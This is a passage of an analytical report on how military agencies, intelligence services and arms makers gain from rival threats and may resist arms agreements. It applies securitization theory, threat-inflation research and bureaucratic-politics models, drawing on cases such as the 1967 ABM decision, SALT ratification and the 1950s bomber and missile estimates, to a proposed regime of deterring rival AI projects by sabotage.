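# Bureaucracies and Industries with a Stake in Threats against Rival Technology Programs

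## What it means to have a stake in a threat

Armed services, intelligence services and weapons laboratories watch, match or hinder the weapons and technology programs of rival states, and private companies supply them. These agencies and companies get money, staff and standing from the threat a rival poses, and an agreement that removes the threat can take some of that away. Scholars have argued for decades over how often they obstruct such agreements to protect themselves, and whether the obstruction changes anything.

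*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state seeking sole dominance through superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says that fear of sabotage could deter every side from seeking such dominance. The proposal gives the problem of a stake in threats a new form, because an agency ordered to be ready to sabotage a rival's AI projects might later resist an agreement that ends the assignment.

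A threat to sabotage a rival's technology program deters only while somebody can carry it out. People have to find the rival's datacenters, get into the networks, keep their access as the rival changes its systems, and practise. In this report, a sabotage mission is an ongoing assignment to do this work, and an organizational stake is the budget, staff, legal authority, contracts or standing that an agency or its suppliers would lose if the mission ended.

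Part of the stake is people's careers. Benjamin Friedman, an American defense analyst who wrote on the subject for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, describes how a security agency settles on a fixed way of doing its job, promotes the people who do the central part of it, and teaches recruits that the job matters. A different job would need a different division of labor and different bosses, which few current bosses want. These incentives influence people without determining what they do, and Friedman adds that people in government often serve the national interest even when it hurts their own interests.

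### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Governments do not ordinarily let their officials wreck a foreign company's datacenter in peacetime, so someone must first persuade others that the danger warrants it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of that persuasion in *Security* (1998), the main book of the Copenhagen School. They call this process securitization, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

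Securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone in authority, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something, which the Copenhagen School calls the "referent object". Traditionally the referent object was the state and the danger was an army, but the school found the same pattern in five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

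Declaring something a security threat is an act as well as a description. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) compares it to placing a bet, giving a promise or naming a ship. A minister who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger. The claim succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Emergency measures then follow, and the speaker may break rules that would otherwise bind. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), refers to "urgent and exceptional measures to deal with the threat". The issue may eventually return to ordinary political bargaining, which the school calls desecuritization.

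Securitization of AI could begin with a president telling the legislature that a rival's next training run, the long computation that produces a new AI system, threatens the country's survival. The country is the referent object, the legislators are the audience, and the emergency measure is a standing permission to break into foreign datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues take the first step themselves when they write that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". Desecuritization would come later, once the two states had agreed on limits or inspections and the permission lapsed. That lapse would hurt an agency that had built itself around the permission.

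In Wæver's account, something becomes a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and he thinks it is hard to stop the people who run a state from using that power for their own ends. He prefers less security and more politics. His chief example is détente, the easing of relations between the Western and Communist blocs in the 1970s and 1980s. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo to overcome it. Western governments removed some of the threats that the Eastern regimes feared, and with them some of the excuses for treating every contact with the West as an attack. Wæver grants that the strategy did not itself cause the revolutions of 1989, but he thinks it softened the regimes beforehand. If he is right, the holders of emergency powers relax their control when they feel safer, which is a reason to ask what would reassure an agency as well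 as what would defeat it.

Wæver also noticed a change in the West. During the 1980s, security establishments distrusted talk of non-military threats because it implied that the military took too large a share of the money, but after 1989 they warmed to it. In late 1989 *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, ran a special issue on the economy, the environment, migration and drugs, which Wæver read as a search for new security problems to replace the old ones. The timing is equally consistent with analysts turning to real problems once the largest one had shrunk, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the topics the journal covered.

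### Security as routine work

Most criticism of the Copenhagen account concerns its treatment of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka 2016) quotes the account's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", then shows that Buzan and his co-authors left it vague who the audience is and how anyone could tell that it had accepted. When Britain decided to invade Iraq in 2003, for example, Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament. Balzacq and his colleagues suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers someone to act.

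Probably only a few people's consent would matter for a sabotage mission, because states keep break-ins and target lists secret. Those people might be a head of government, a few ministers and some legislators on an intelligence committee. Most of what they knew about the danger would come from the agency asking for permission.

Didier Bigo, who has studied police, border and intelligence services in Europe, calls the people who work in them "insecurity professionals". As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka summarize him, these professionals have joined migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single continuum of dangers and treat all of it as a security matter, which crowds out other ways of seeing it, such as a question of social inequality. Their authority rests on the belief that they know more about the danger than outsiders do. They produce insecurity through routine work,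 by exchanging data, sorting people into categories and extending their methods to new problems, and nobody has to give a speech or declare an emergency for this to happen.

*Security Practices* (2010), which Bigo wrote with Balzacq, Basaran and two others, attributes the blending of police and military work since the 1970s less to any dramatic change in crime or violence than to struggles among the security professions. This is close to saying that the professions competed over missions first and described the threat afterward.

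Thierry Balzacq objects that the Copenhagen School relies too heavily on words. The same sentence about survival can persuade people in one country and sound absurd in another, depending on who says it, what the listeners have lived through and which institutions are ready to act on it. Balzacq and colleagues write that speech acts are "not sufficient to understand how security operates". A state of emergency is not a reliable sign of security at work either. Tugba Basaran, a member of the same group, found that governments had used ordinary laws to create airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional measures.

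Whether speech or routine sustains a sabotage mission matters to anyone who hopes to end it by agreement. If speech sustains it, a leader can end it with another speech and a signature. If routine sustains it, the budget lines, target files, training courses and job titles will continue after the leader has changed course until somebody stops each of them. The account based on routine seems to describe agencies better, but it is harder to test because a determined reader can interpret almost any office procedure as producing insecurity. Studies of securitization have also concentrated on successful cases, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka acknowledge, so they provide little evidence of how often an agency or a minister tries and fails to get something accepted as a threat.

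### Threat inflation, honest error and prudence

For the Copenhagen School, a danger can count as a security issue whether or not it is real. But judging whether an agency misled its government requires asking about the danger itself. Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Friedman defines it as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and he stresses that the speaker need not be lying. For example, someone might warn a beginner on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, without mentioning that an avalanche in New Hampshire is very unlikely.

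Much of the research grew out of the Iraq war of 2003. Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* studied the American debate in the months before the war and concluded that open democratic argument had failed to challenge President George W. Bush's case for it. *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh 2007) compared that episode with early American estimates of the Soviet threat and the escalation in Vietnam. Scholars disagree about why threat inflation succeeds. A volume edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer compares four competing explanations: realism, which starts from power among states; domestic politics; psychology; and constructivism, the family of theories about shared ideas to which securitization belongs. Organizational stakes matter mainly in the domestic politics explanation. Under the other three, a country could badly overrate a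 danger even if nobody were protecting a budget.

Threat inflation is hard to tell from honest error. Friedman complains that most scholars blame misperception too readily, partly because the remedy is better analysis, which scholars can supply, and partly because that remedy threatens no important organization. He thinks officials want a policy first and then use an estimate of danger to justify it. That is plausible for some estimates, but intelligence services also miss dangers they would have benefited greatly from finding, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Friedman himself cites as a standard example in the literature on misperception.

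A run of false alarms does not prove bad faith either. Suppose that ignoring a real attack would do twenty times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes. A sensible planner will then prepare whenever the chance of attack exceeds one in twenty, and near that threshold about nineteen alarms in twenty will be false. Such worst-case planning is prudent, but it becomes threat inflation when the planner leaves out the odds and presents the worst case as the expected one. Friedman admits that the two are hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn.

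Some evidence can help show whether an agency inflated a threat. An honest estimate should fall when the evidence weakens, but an agency protecting its mission has reason to warn more urgently as the threat fades. Researchers can also compare the agency's estimates with those of outsiders who have the same evidence and no budget at risk, and its officials' public statements with what they wrote to each other privately. The fair standard is what people could have known at the time, because an estimate can prove badly wrong without having been inflated, and an inflated one can come true by luck.

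A speaker's gain from a warning is not enough reason to dismiss it. A missile manufacturer profits from the news that a rival is building missiles, but the news may be true. The agencies with the largest stakes often hold the best information, since few others own satellites or can get inside a foreign network. Friedman observes that people who choose a career in defense tend to believe in threats already, much as scholars of development tend to believe in foreign aid, so many of the agencies' staff were worried before they were hired. Skeptics have interests too. Friedman's own chapter comes from an institute that favors small government, and its closing recommendations include longer-lasting caps on military spending, though it may still be right. A speaker's stake is a good reason to look for a second source, but it is no guide to whether that source will confirm the warning.

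### Who gains, and by what route

The largest group with such stakes is usually called the military-industrial complex, a phrase that President Dwight Eisenhower made famous in his 1961 farewell address. It refers to the network of armed services, arms makers and legislators that gain from military spending. A union that wants jobs, a mayor who wants a base and a service that wants an aircraft do not have to coordinate, although the phrase suggests a plot. Friedman quotes Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, as writing that a thousand and one unrelated decisions could have "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

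This rests on an argument Friedman takes from the economist Mancur Olson. When a policy benefits a few people a lot and harms everyone else a little, the few organize to keep it, and the rest don't find it worthwhile to learn how it affects them. An agreement that ends a military mission does the reverse. It makes the whole public slightly safer but takes away a small number of people's livelihoods, so the theory predicts that those few will fight the agreement much harder than the public will defend it.

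Sabotage of AI projects fits this pattern imperfectly. Friedman expects large, unified organizations that many people in Congress and industry depend on, such as the US Air Force, to have the strongest urge to promote threats, and small ones to have a weaker urge. A unit that breaks into datacenters would be small and secret, with few jobs in any legislator's district. An air force that kept a plan to bomb them would have many other missions and would lose little if it had to give this one up. Some domestic companies would also have a strong reason to want the threats to stop, because their own datacenters would be among the rival's targets. When a policy greatly benefits some groups and greatly harms others, Friedman expects open controversy and a more balanced result.

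A stake of any size affects an agreement only if someone acts on it, which can happen through five main channels. One is the intelligence estimate. Security agencies prefer to be the only judges of the threats that concern them, and when they can't be, they use their own analysts to compete with everyone else's. An independent service such as the Central Intelligence Agency has more reason to get the answer right, because accuracy is its job. According to Friedman, it still moves toward the military view when military analysts persuade it, when it fears being alone in its judgment, or when the president it serves has already adopted that view. The problem would be acute with a sabotage mission, because the people inside the rival's networks would have a stake in the threat and would also be among the best witnesses to whether the rival was keeping the agreement.

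Technical advice concerns the agreement more than the enemy. Before signing, leaders want to know whether each side can verify that the other complies, and whether their own country can do without what it would give up. The people able to answer often work for the organization whose mission is in question or are funded by it, and analysts with such funding tend to answer only the questions their sponsors ask. An adviser can block a proposal, without saying anything false, by insisting on a standard of proof that no inspection could meet.

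Agencies also have allies in the legislature and the press. American legislators typically join the defense committees because they have a base or factory at home, and they rarely attack the threat claims used to justify funding for a colleague's base or factory. Arms companies say little about threats in public because their interest is obvious. Instead, they sponsor studies, lobby, and spread subcontracts across many districts. Reporters depend on officials for access and secret information. These alliances matter most when an agreement needs legislative consent. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so just over a third of senators can block it.

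An agency can resist an agreement even after it is signed, because the agency often has to carry it out. It can delay, interpret its orders narrowly, or continue forbidden work and report that it has stopped. Presidents have limited time to police this, and Friedman notes that firing an official for insubordination is troublesome and sometimes causes a scandal. Evasion is even easier when the work is covert. Access to a foreign network for spying can often be used for sabotage too, so an agency might formally give up its sabotage mission while keeping nearly all of the means to carry it out.

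Finally, an agency can demand something in return for its consent. A leader who would rather not fight grants it money, a new program or a guarantee about the future, and the agency drops its objections. Political scientists call this a side payment. The agreement survives, though it costs more, and the side payment may preserve some of the capacity that the agreement was meant to remove. An agency that demands a lot is not necessarily greedy, since a guarantee that it can restart its work if the other side cheats may be sensible insurance.

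An agency's opposition and an agreement's failure can occur together without the first having caused the second. Leaders who never wanted an agreement find it convenient to let a general or a laboratory director object on their behalf, and rival governments have reasons of their own to walk away. Agreements that went through over an agency's objections, or with its help, therefore carry as much information as the ones that collapsed. For every case, from the missile scare of the 1950s to the AI companies of today, the questions are the same:

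1. Who had a stake in the threat, and what did they stand to lose?
2. Which of the five channels did they use, if any?
3. What happened to the agreement, and would it have gone differently without them?

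## Bureaucratic politics as an explanation of arms control decisions

The bureaucratic politics model is the view that government decisions result from bargaining among officials who represent their organizations. Its best-known version comes from studies of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

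### Three explanations of one crisis

Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) explains the American blockade in three ways. One treats the state as a single rational person who weighs the consequences of each option and picks the one that best serves the country's goals. On this account, the blockade made sense because it showed firmness and kept an air strike in reserve.

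Another explanation is organizational routine. A government consists of large organizations that follow standing procedures, so its leaders mostly choose among options those organizations have already prepared. When President Kennedy's advisers asked about a small air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the Air Force had only a plan for a bombardment of about 500 sorties to accompany an invasion, though there were only about 40 known missile sites. It had also classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a small strike would hit them all. Civilian experts found the following week that the missiles were not mobile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

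The last explanation is bargaining among officials who run different organizations, see different parts of the problem and want different things. What the government does may be a compromise that none of them would have picked. The slogan for this explanation is "where you stand depends on where you sit." Officials needn't be cynical to take their organization's side. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the book that grew out of the paper, Allison writes that career officials come to believe the health of their organization is vital to the national interest.

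Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon in the late 1960s, wrote in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that such officials first defend their organization's essence. This is the dominant group's shared view of the work the organization exists to do and the capabilities it needs for that work. Air Force officers, for example, long saw their essence as flying combat aircraft. Officials also care about the budget, control over their own people and operations, and morale, which suffers when the work that brings promotion loses its importance. The leaders of such an agency could turn down money for a task they think belongs to somebody else.

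### The missile defense of 1967

On September 18, 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told news editors in San Francisco that the United States should not build a large antiballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down Soviet warheads. He said the Soviet Union could defeat it by firing more warheads or dummies than there were interceptors, and that after spending billions both countries would be back where they had started. He then announced that the United States would build a smaller system against China.

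Halperin used this episode as his main case. *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of his book's second edition, lists four oddities in it. President Lyndon Johnson had asked Congress in January for money to deploy a system, but put off the decision to start until he had tried to open arms talks with Moscow. McNamara announced a deployment at the end of a speech against deployment. He described the system as a defense against China, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, and senior senators described it as the first step toward a full defense against the Soviet Union. The construction that followed looked just like the start of the large system McNamara had warned against.

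It is hard to find one set of national goals that would produce all this. *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (Halperin, 1972) therefore breaks the affair into several distinct decisions and actions, each needing its own explanation.

McNamara reported in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Joint Chiefs had again recommended deploying the Nike-X system at once, with a thin defense of the whole country and a local defense of 25 cities. The chiefs repeated the recommendation to Johnson at a meeting in January 1967. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, which reproduces a record of the discussion, the science adviser James Killian doubted that even a limited first step was needed and called anything beyond it "extremely dangerous". Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, sided with the chiefs.

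Bargaining explains the oddities quite well. Johnson could not satisfy both McNamara and the chiefs, so he gave each something. In January the chiefs got money in the budget and McNamara got a delay. The delay depended on talks with Moscow, and Time's *The Missing Card* reported that Moscow never really let talks on ABM systems get started. A thin system against China then let McNamara keep his objection to the thick one on record and let the chiefs begin building. Johnson never said publicly which of them had described the system correctly, which makes sense if a clear answer would have lost him one side's support. The chiefs' advice, their allies in the Senate and their control over the design were three of the channels through which an agency can act on a stake.

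The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, also attributes the decision to pressure from the Joint Chiefs and congressional hawks. Other explanations remain plausible. McNamara noted in his memorandum that China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles and that the Soviet Union had begun building defenses around Moscow, so the decision could also have been a rational response to foreign threats. Some critics quoted in Time thought that one real target of the system was the administration's opponents at home, which suggests electoral motives more than military pressure. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares national interest, bureaucratic politics, the military-industrial complex and domestic politics as competing explanations of this decision and of President Nixon's in 1969, which turned the system toward defending American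 missiles.

Bureaucratic politics also has trouble explaining the timing of the decision. As Time's *The ABM* recounts, the military and Congress had pressed for a missile defense for years, and McNamara and the White House had resisted them. Constant pressure can't explain why a president gives way in one year and not another. The most likely explanations for the timing are the lack of talks, the news from China and Moscow, and the election due in 1968.

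### Budgets, autonomy and the price of consent

A list of an agency's interests doesn't show how it weighs one against another, which matters when it is offered new work in place of old. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the Pentagon, gave the simplest answer in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that the head of a bureau tries to maximize its total budget, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage mostly grow with it. The bureau also knows its own costs better than the legislators who fund it, so it can get more money than they would grant if they were well informed. Such a bureau would switch from preparing to sabotage a rival's facilities to inspecting them if that brought it even a slightly larger budget.

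The political scientist James Q. Wilson replied in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than money. By autonomy he meant a distinct task with few rivals and few outsiders able to interfere. J. Edgar Hoover kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for years because the work carried a risk of corruption and scandal, even though it would have brought more money and agents. If Wilson is right, an agency will turn down well-funded work if it has to share the field with others or answer to more overseers, and it might accept a smaller budget for a task it alone controls.

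Both views fit into one condition for consent. An agency accepts an agreement when its budget and autonomy under the agreement, plus any side payment, at least equal what it has without the agreement. If *B* is the yearly budget, *A* is autonomy on some scale, *w* is the amount of money the agency would give up for one point of autonomy, and *S* is the side payment, the condition is:

*B*(with) + *w* × *A*(with) + *S* ≥ *B*(without) + *w* × *A*(without)

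Niskanen's bureau has a *w* of zero, and Wilson's has a large one.

The numbers in this example are invented. A sabotage unit has a budget of $400 million a year and scores 10 out of 10 for autonomy, since few people know what it does. An agreement would end its mission and turn it into an inspection service with a budget of $450 million a year. Its autonomy would fall to 4, because inspectors report to a joint commission and several legislative committees.

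| Invented case | Budget ($ million) | Autonomy | Worth to the unit if *w* = 0 | Worth to the unit if *w* = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage mission continues | 400 | 10 | 400 | 600 |
| Inspection, many overseers | 450 | 4 | 450 | 530 |
| Inspection, control of own hiring and methods | 450 | 8 | 450 | 610 |

A unit that cares only about money accepts the inspection job, but one that would pay $20 million for a point of autonomy refuses unless it gets a side payment of $70 million a year. The leader could instead let the unit choose its own staff and methods, which might raise its autonomy to 8, enough for it to accept without extra money. Anyone who assumes that agencies want only money may therefore offer money when more autonomy would be enough.

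The right-hand side of the condition, what the agency has without the agreement, depends on what the agency expects to happen if it refuses. If its leaders think the legislature will cut the sabotage mission to $300 million anyway, refusing is worth only $500 million to them when *w* is $20 million, and they will accept even the closely supervised inspection job. The agency must also find the promised side payments believable, because it gives up its mission now and collects most of the compensation in later budgets that nobody can guarantee. The condition covers only when an agency will consent, and most of the model's critics have concentrated on whether the government needs that consent.

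### How much a president can impose

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, accused Allison, Halperin and others of greatly understating presidents' power. The president picks the heads of the large departments, decides whose advice to hear, moves tasks between agencies and has more influence over budgets than anyone else. An agency that wants more money or standing therefore needs his goodwill. Krasner accepted that agencies can set policy when the president isn't paying attention, but he held the president responsible, since presidents attend to what they value.

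Krasner also found that officials' positions in the Cuban missile crisis often didn't match their agencies' interests. The military urged the use of force, but the secretary of defense favored diplomacy at first. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, two of the most influential advisers, represented no agency. Allison had emphasized a ten-day delay before a U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba, which he attributed to a quarrel between the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency over who would fly it. Krasner pointed out that an engine failure and bad weather accounted for five of the ten days.

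Krasner's worry was partly moral. If government bureaucracies make the decisions, voters can't sensibly punish anyone for a bad war or a lost treaty, and leaders have a convenient excuse.

Krasner found Allison more convincing about what happens after a decision. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time, and the Navy apparently failed to do so promptly. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew of any contact with Soviet vessels. Kennedy was giving the crisis almost all his time. An arms agreement has to last for years, under leaders who will think about it perhaps a few times a year, so Krasner's argument suggests that agencies have their best opportunity to influence it after it is signed.

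Robert Art made a related criticism in *Policy Sciences* in 1973, arguing that bargaining among officials explains little when they all share the same picture of the world. When the United States intervened in Korea and in the Dominican Republic, for example, senior officials agreed that only force would work. Art expected agencies to get their way mainly on "institutional bread and butter issues", such as procurement, when neither the president nor the important members of Congress care much about the outcome. Even then, their success would depend on their allies in Congress, how hard their own chiefs would fight, and how determined the president was.

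Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, similarly found that presidents are strongest in setting the agenda, in choosing among options and in crises, while bureaucratic politics best explains how mid-level career officials behave and how options are drafted. Because agencies draft the options, a president's choice is not quite as free as Krasner suggests.

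### Trouble in the logic

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accepted that agencies can matter but thought that Allison had not built usable models. They argued that his model of the rational state was bound to compare poorly with his other models because it was too crude. The state faced no uncertainty and did not systematically consider how its rival would respond. A better rational model can explain behavior that looks like internal confusion. For example, one country may want to inspect closely only if the other is cheating, while the other wants to cheat only if inspections are lax. Neither has a choice that is always best, so each does best by being unpredictable. An outsider who saw the inspections tighten and slacken might wrongly suspect a bureaucratic quarrel.

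They objected to the routine model for a different reason, which was Allison's assumption that organizations following simple rules behave in simple, predictable ways. Chess has only six kinds of pieces and a handful of rules, yet nobody will ever exhaust its possible games. Organizations can also do better than their members. If three teams work separately on a missile component and each has an even chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is seven in eight.

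Their questions about bargaining bear most directly on arms control. They asked why a president would bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss, and found two reasons in the older literature. A subordinate may have supporters outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or may know things that the president doesn't. A subordinate with neither advantage can only offer advice. They also criticized Allison for not distinguishing between two kinds of disagreement. Officials who want different things have to bargain, but officials who want the same thing and disagree about the facts can try to persuade each other. A general who says that a treaty can't be verified may be defending his budget, or he may believe it, in which case better inspection technology would do more to win him over than the offer of a new bomber.

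Finally, they thought the bargaining model had too many parts. It includes personality, position, debts, style and misunderstanding, so an analyst can use it to explain any outcome once it is known.

### Two tests

Jerel Rosati applied the model to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations with the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons, in a 1981 *World Politics* article. He compared how two administrations made American SALT policy, looking at who took part, how involved the president was and how the government arrived at its positions. Under Johnson, who left most of the work to the departments, policy emerged from bargaining much as the model predicts. The model fitted badly under Nixon, because he and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept the main decisions in the White House. The weapons and the departments were largely the same in both periods, which makes presidential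 attention a plausible cause of the difference, though a comparison of two administrations can't establish it. According to Bendor and Hammond, Kohl tested several models of how presidents and their subordinates deal with each other and similarly found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his aides gave an issue little attention or had no clear preference.

Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested the model on US Navy budgets, where it should have done especially well. Navy officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and both participants and scholars had described the budget as a fight among them. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, comes from one of these unions and has great influence over what the Navy buys. If officials favor their own union, spending should shift when a chief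 from a different union takes over.

Rhodes looked for this in three sets of figures: the share of the procurement budget that went to aircraft from 1956 to 1988, the tonnage of each kind of ship ordered from 1953 to 1988, and the yearly change in the fleet's makeup from 1950 to 1986. He used regression, which separates the influence of several factors, to compare years under an aviator, a submariner and a surface sailor. He allowed for wars in all three measures and for long-run trends in the two purchasing measures.

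Rhodes found no sign that chiefs favored their own union. In the aircraft figures, the only statistically significant result was a slow decline in aircraft's share of the procurement budget over the decades. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface sailor, wrote in his memoirs that he had corrected an overemphasis on aviation. But aircraft's share averaged 34.5 percent under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under his three predecessors, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it was only 31.6 percent under his immediate predecessor. Submariners as chiefs were associated with fewer new surface warships but not with more submarines. Rhodes concluded that ideas about what a navy is for predicted the composition of the fleet better than the interests of whoever was in charge.

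This finding seriously weakens the claim that where officials stand depends on where they sit. It is also a reason to be cautious about memoirs, since Zumwalt seems to have sincerely believed that he had moved the money. It does less to weaken the claim that agencies resist arms control, because Rhodes compared factions inside one service, and all three could still have united against a treaty that shrank the Navy. Ships take years to design and build, so a chief who serves a few years inherits most of his program. Civilian leaders also sometimes picked moderates for the job, which would hide the effect Rhodes sought.

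### What presidents pay for a treaty

American presidents often buy the Senate votes they need for a treaty with promises of military spending. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why some presidents pay more than others. In their model each politician values civilian consumption and also a good outcome in the contest with a rival. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on arms and its rival spends *f*, a politician's satisfaction is:

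*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how hawkish the politician is.

In a hypothetical example, the country spends 5 percent of its resources on arms and its rival spends 4 percent. A politician with a *g* of 0.25 would like to spend 6 percent, while one with a *g* of 0.16 would like to spend 4 percent even if the rival cut nothing. A president with the lower *g* would sign a treaty to cut spending to 4 percent whether or not he expected the rival to cheat, so senators learn nothing about the treaty's safety from his support.

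A president can reassure other senators about an arms control treaty by winning the endorsement of a hawkish senator with expert knowledge. The endorsement is informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand much larger concessions to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

Kreps and her colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. Nixon's SALT I agreements of 1972 passed the Senate easily. One of them, the ABM Treaty, limited each country to two missile defense sites. Senators approved it by 88 votes to 2, five years after the Joint Chiefs had won the deployment of missile defenses. The chiefs had asked for new weapons at the last minute and obtained investments in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what it promised them, so Nixon gave up very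 little. This fits the consent condition, since the chiefs supported limits on existing programs and received new programs.

President Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II in 1979. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator respected on defense, wanted military spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter offered about 4 percent in December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

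The contrast between George W. Bush and Barack Obama is similar. The Senate approved Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia 95 to 0 after almost no bargaining. To get the New START treaty of 2010 approved, Obama promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal, then raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he most wanted to persuade, withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer in place, won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker, and the treaty passed 71 to 26.

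Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effect of relations with Moscow, which were worse in 1979 and 2010 than in 1972 and 2002. The argument is also mainly about senators, and Kreps and colleagues set aside concessions to the Joint Chiefs, whose backing they regard as necessary but not always sufficient. They add that few interest groups get directly involved in arms control and that those that do tend to be ideological, which is some evidence against the idea of a powerful lobby of arms makers. But senators usually wanted more weapons spending in return for their support, so the services and their suppliers gained whether or not they had asked for it. The nuclear weapons laboratories bargained more openly over the test ban.

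### What evidence would count

The bargaining model can explain almost any decision after the fact, so the best evidence for it is a successful prediction that could have failed. If the model is right, it should be possible to predict officials' views from the offices they hold before anyone knows the outcome, and those views should change when an official moves to a different agency. An agency's opposition to an agreement should weaken when it acquires a stake in the agreement, even without new information about the rival. Agencies with allies in the legislature should also get more from the bargaining than equally worried agencies without them.

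The terms on which an agency drops its objection are especially good evidence of why it objected. If military chiefs say that a treaty can't be verified and then accept it in exchange for a new bomber, with the inspection provisions unchanged, verification was probably not their main concern. This isn't conclusive, because the bomber might make cheating less dangerous. A concession with no military use, such as guaranteed jobs at a particular site, would be better evidence that the agency was protecting itself.

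The bureaucratic politics model would be less convincing if agency heads regularly supported agreements that shrank their agencies without getting anything in return, or if presidents overrode united opposition without political damage. It would also be less convincing if governments with very different agencies made the same choice when they faced the same danger. Another test is to compare the military services' estimates of Soviet missiles with what the Soviet Union actually built.

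## The missile gap and the Team B estimate

From 1955 to 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast a large Soviet lead, first in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles, but neither lead appeared. Each armed service made its own forecast of Soviet missiles, and the government later declassified the numbers, so we can compare what each service predicted with what it stood to gain.

### From bombers to missiles

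On July 13, 1955, American air attachés watching a display over Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union owned about twice as many as it had flown. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that analysts then projected the fleet's growth by working out the floor space of the Moscow factory from captured German photographs and assuming two shifts of workers, a steady gain in efficiency and a second factory later. They forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had found that a Soviet planner would need about 500 to attack the United States, which made the forecast look sound.

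The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no authority to analyze Soviet forces at the time, but its economists could study Soviet military spending, and a group under Edward Proctor used that authority to study the bomber force. They noticed that the tail numbers on photographed Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also had money at stake, since a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for funds, sided with the CIA.

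In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which ended the quarrel. In November the agencies jointly forecast, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it rushed. Kaplan found no solid evidence for this. By his account, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the same number.

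Budgets can't fully explain the new forecast, because the CIA's analysts accepted it and the CIA bought no missiles. They had been right about the bombers but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force aimed at the United States. Their own stake was in getting a share of the work on strategic forces, which they could best do by contradicting the Air Force with good evidence.

### Leaks and the campaign of 1960

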